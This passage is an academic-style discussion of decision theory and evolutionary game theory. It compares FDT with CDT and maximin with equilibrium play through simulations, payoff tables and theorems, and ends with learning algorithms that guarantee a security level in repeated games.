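The paper's second experiment uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One box always holds 1,000. The other holds 10,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing both full. FDT agents take only the larger prize when they see it and average 9,910, while CDT agents take both boxes and average 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that after 200 generations it made no difference whether the population had started with only CDT agents. When Topper drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. FDT has no advantage when the prizes are too close in size or the predictor is too inaccurate, because FDT agents then take both boxes as well.

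Maximin does not favor either policy here. An FDT agent who finds the larger prize missing takes the 1,000, so both policies have a worst outcome of 1,000, and the higher average does not come with a lower minimum.

Topper hoped to settle the dispute over this problem by experiment instead of philosophical argument, but the experiment assumes an answer to it. Schwarz argued that FDT agents come out ahead only if we count how often each type finds the box full. The simulation includes that count because agents reproduce according to their total earnings, which depend on how often they find the box full. Someone who thinks that rationality concerns what to do once the money is visible can therefore accept all the simulation's results without agreeing that they settle the dispute.

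In the last experiment, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the agents guess at random. The FDT agents take account of all three types, while the CDT agents take account of every type but their own. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68, and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right. FDT ends up with about 78% of the population and CDT with 22%.

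This result comes almost entirely from how the CDT agents work. CDT allows an agent to predict what others like it will do, as long as it treats their guesses as unaffected by its own. If both types had forecast everyone correctly, all of them would have guessed 20, the average would have been 30, and they would have tied. Topper admits that the CDT agents' behaviour is "perhaps rather shallow".

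### Maximin players among equilibrium players

In the prisoner's dilemma, maximin and equilibrium play are the same, so none of these experiments can tell them apart. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare them in a symmetric game with three options. The row player's payoffs are:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. The maximin strategy is to choose y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, which guarantees 5.5. When the two types meet, they earn:

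| | Against a maximin player | Against an equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin player | 6.125 | 5.75 |
| Equilibrium player | 5.625 | 5.75 |

Two maximin players thus earn more than two equilibrium players. If maximin players make up a share m of the population, they earn m/2 more on average than equilibrium players. Maximin players can invade a population of equilibrium players because they tie with the residents and do better when they meet each other, but equilibrium players can't invade a population of maximin players.

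Maximin is stable only when no other types are present. An agent who always chose y would spread, because it would earn 7.625 against maximin players, who earn only 6.125 against each other. The maximin players would lose share without being worse off, since they earn 6.5 against y. Hargreaves Heap and Seven make the same point about another of their games, where an invader earns 7 against a maximin player, who earns 8 instead of 6.

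Agents who know they are facing exact copies of themselves can do better than either type. Because both will follow the same policy, FDT or EDT agents would choose y and get 8 each, the most any shared policy can give them. If an agent is wrong about its opponent, it could get as little as 4, less than the maximin player is guaranteed.

### How often maximin comes out ahead

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when two maximin players have only two options each, there is always an equilibrium in which at least one of them would do as well or better. In the earlier game of Chicken, two maximin drivers both swerve and get 3 each, which is more than the 2 each gets in the mixed equilibrium. But in another equilibrium, one driver goes straight and gets 4. They suggest that people may think badly of maximin partly because nearly all textbook games give each player only two options.

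If at least one player has three or more options, two maximin players can both do better than they would in any equilibrium. In one game where one player has two options and the other has three, maximin players get 7/3 each, while the only equilibrium gives them 3/2 and 2. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, apart from borderline cases, small changes to the payoffs don't affect this ranking. The opposite ranking is just as robust and can occur when each player has only two options.

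Their other theorems take any equilibrium of any two-player game and build a new game by adding amounts to each player's payoffs that depend only on what the other player does. This never changes which of a player's options is better, so the equilibria stay the same, but it can change her worst outcomes. The amounts can be chosen so that each player's security level equals her payoff in the original equilibrium, which means maximin players always do at least as well as they would in that equilibrium. If both players randomise in the equilibrium and at least one has three options, the amounts can be chosen to make a pair of maximin players better off than in the equilibrium by any margin.

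The construction can also make maximin do worse than the equilibrium. In one of their examples, the equilibrium payoff is 5.25 and the maximin pair gets 6. Adding 1 to a player's payoffs when the other chooses y, and subtracting 1 when the other chooses z, leaves the equilibrium payoff and the maximin strategy unchanged but reduces what the maximin pair gets to 5. These theorems refute the claim that maximin must do worse, but they are no reason to adopt it, because its advantage can appear or disappear when amounts that a player can't control are added to the payoffs. This is much the same objection as the one based on Milnor's column linearity.

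A count of simpler games gives a better idea of frequency. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which each player has three options and ranks the nine outcomes without ties, considering only unmixed strategies. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium. Within that third:

| Comparison | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Maximin and equilibrium coincide | 72.72% |
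| Both players do better with equilibrium | 23.42% |
| Both players do better with maximin | 3.86% |

The paper correctly concludes that neither rule dominates the other, but where they differ, equilibrium wins about six times as often.

Maximin does have a natural advantage in some conflicts. In one of the paper's economic examples, two players have 100 units each and divide them between arms and production. They then share their combined output in proportion to their arms. A maximin player prepares for a fully armed opponent and puts about 41 units into arms, because against such an opponent the production lost by adding more would outweigh the larger share. In equilibrium, each player puts 50 into arms. Two maximin players end up with 58.6 each, and two equilibrium players with 50 each. A maximin player can still be exploited, though only mildly. An opponent making the best reply would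 put 49.6 into arms and get 59.4, leaving her with 49.6.

### Evolving a fair share

Rawls applies maximin to positions in society, and evolution might favour this use of maximin even where it doesn't favour cautious individuals. Radžvilas (2011), in *Rawlsian "Justice" and the Evolutionary Theory of Games*, considers two people who each demand part of $10 without consulting the other. Each gets what they demanded if the demands total at most $10, and nothing otherwise. Behind a veil of ignorance, maximin recommends $5 each. Someone who maximises expected dollars would be just as happy with a split of $4 and $6 if a coin toss decided who got which.

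Radžvilas accepts Harsanyi's criticisms of maximin as a rule of choice and looks for another explanation of equal sharing. Demanding $5 is evolutionarily stable because, in a population where everyone does so, anyone who demands more gets nothing and anyone who demands less gets less. If equal thirds of the population demand $5, $2 and $6, their average payoffs are $3.33, $2 and $2 respectively, and in the simulation those who demand $5 eventually replace the rest.

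The outcome depends on where the population starts. Suppose the available demands are $5, $3 and $7. A population can get trapped with 3/7 of its members demanding $3 and 4/7 demanding $7. Both groups then average $3, less than the $5 they would get from equal division. A newcomer who demanded $5 would average only $2.14, so that demand can't spread. The population with demands of $2 and $6 has a similar trap but avoids it when it starts from equal thirds.

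Radžvilas discusses two ways out of the trap. The first is for people to meet others who make the same demand more often, which makes equal sharing more likely. But people who demand $7 would do better to avoid each other, and the trap becomes more likely in simulations with that pattern. The second is learning. If those who demanded $3 learned to demand $5 a third of the time, the population would settle with two-thirds of its members using this mixed strategy and everyone averaging $3.11. Somebody who always demanded $5 would average $3.33 in that population, so it could leave the trap and move to equal shares. This requires the whole group to change its habits fairly quickly, which Radžvilas thinks is plausible in small prehistoric communities but admits involves guesswork.

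Equal division evolves here, and maximin recommends it only when used as Rawls uses it. An individual who applied maximin to her own payoff when the possible demands were $3, $5 and $7 would demand $3, the only demand that always succeeds. People who demand $7 survive in the population only because cautious people like her demand $3. Radžvilas also concedes that the explanation involves giving up Rawls's aim of showing that fairness is rational, and that it treats everyone as having the same needs.

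### Learners that protect their security level

The agents in most of these simulations can't change their strategy during their lives. But an agent that plays the same opponent many times can start by cooperating and become more cautious if it does badly. For example, in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the security level is 1, an agent could cooperate until its total payoff falls 10 below what it would have had from 1 per round, and then always defect. Over 1,000 rounds, it would average at least 0.99 against any opponent and 3 against a copy of itself. Its total shortfall can't exceed 10, so the possible shortfall per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

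A guarantee of this sort still leaves the agent open to exploitation. Suppose its opponent cooperates in one round out of three. The agent gets 3 once and 0 twice, which averages 1, its security level, so its shortfall never grows large enough for it to stop cooperating. Its opponent averages 4.33.

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed a more demanding standard in 2004. A learning program should approach its security level against every opponent, approach the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents, and do nearly as well as possible against itself. They gave an algorithm that meets all three requirements when the chosen class is opponents who never change their strategy. The exploiter above would fall within that class if it cooperated at random a third of the time. A program that learned this would defect and average 1 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or about 2.33.

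In 2005, Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich presented M-Qubed, a reinforcement learning program with similar aims. They proved that it does not learn to accept less than its security level, but their evidence that it learns to cooperate with copies of itself came from experiments. Cooperation is harder to prove because it also depends on what the other program learns.
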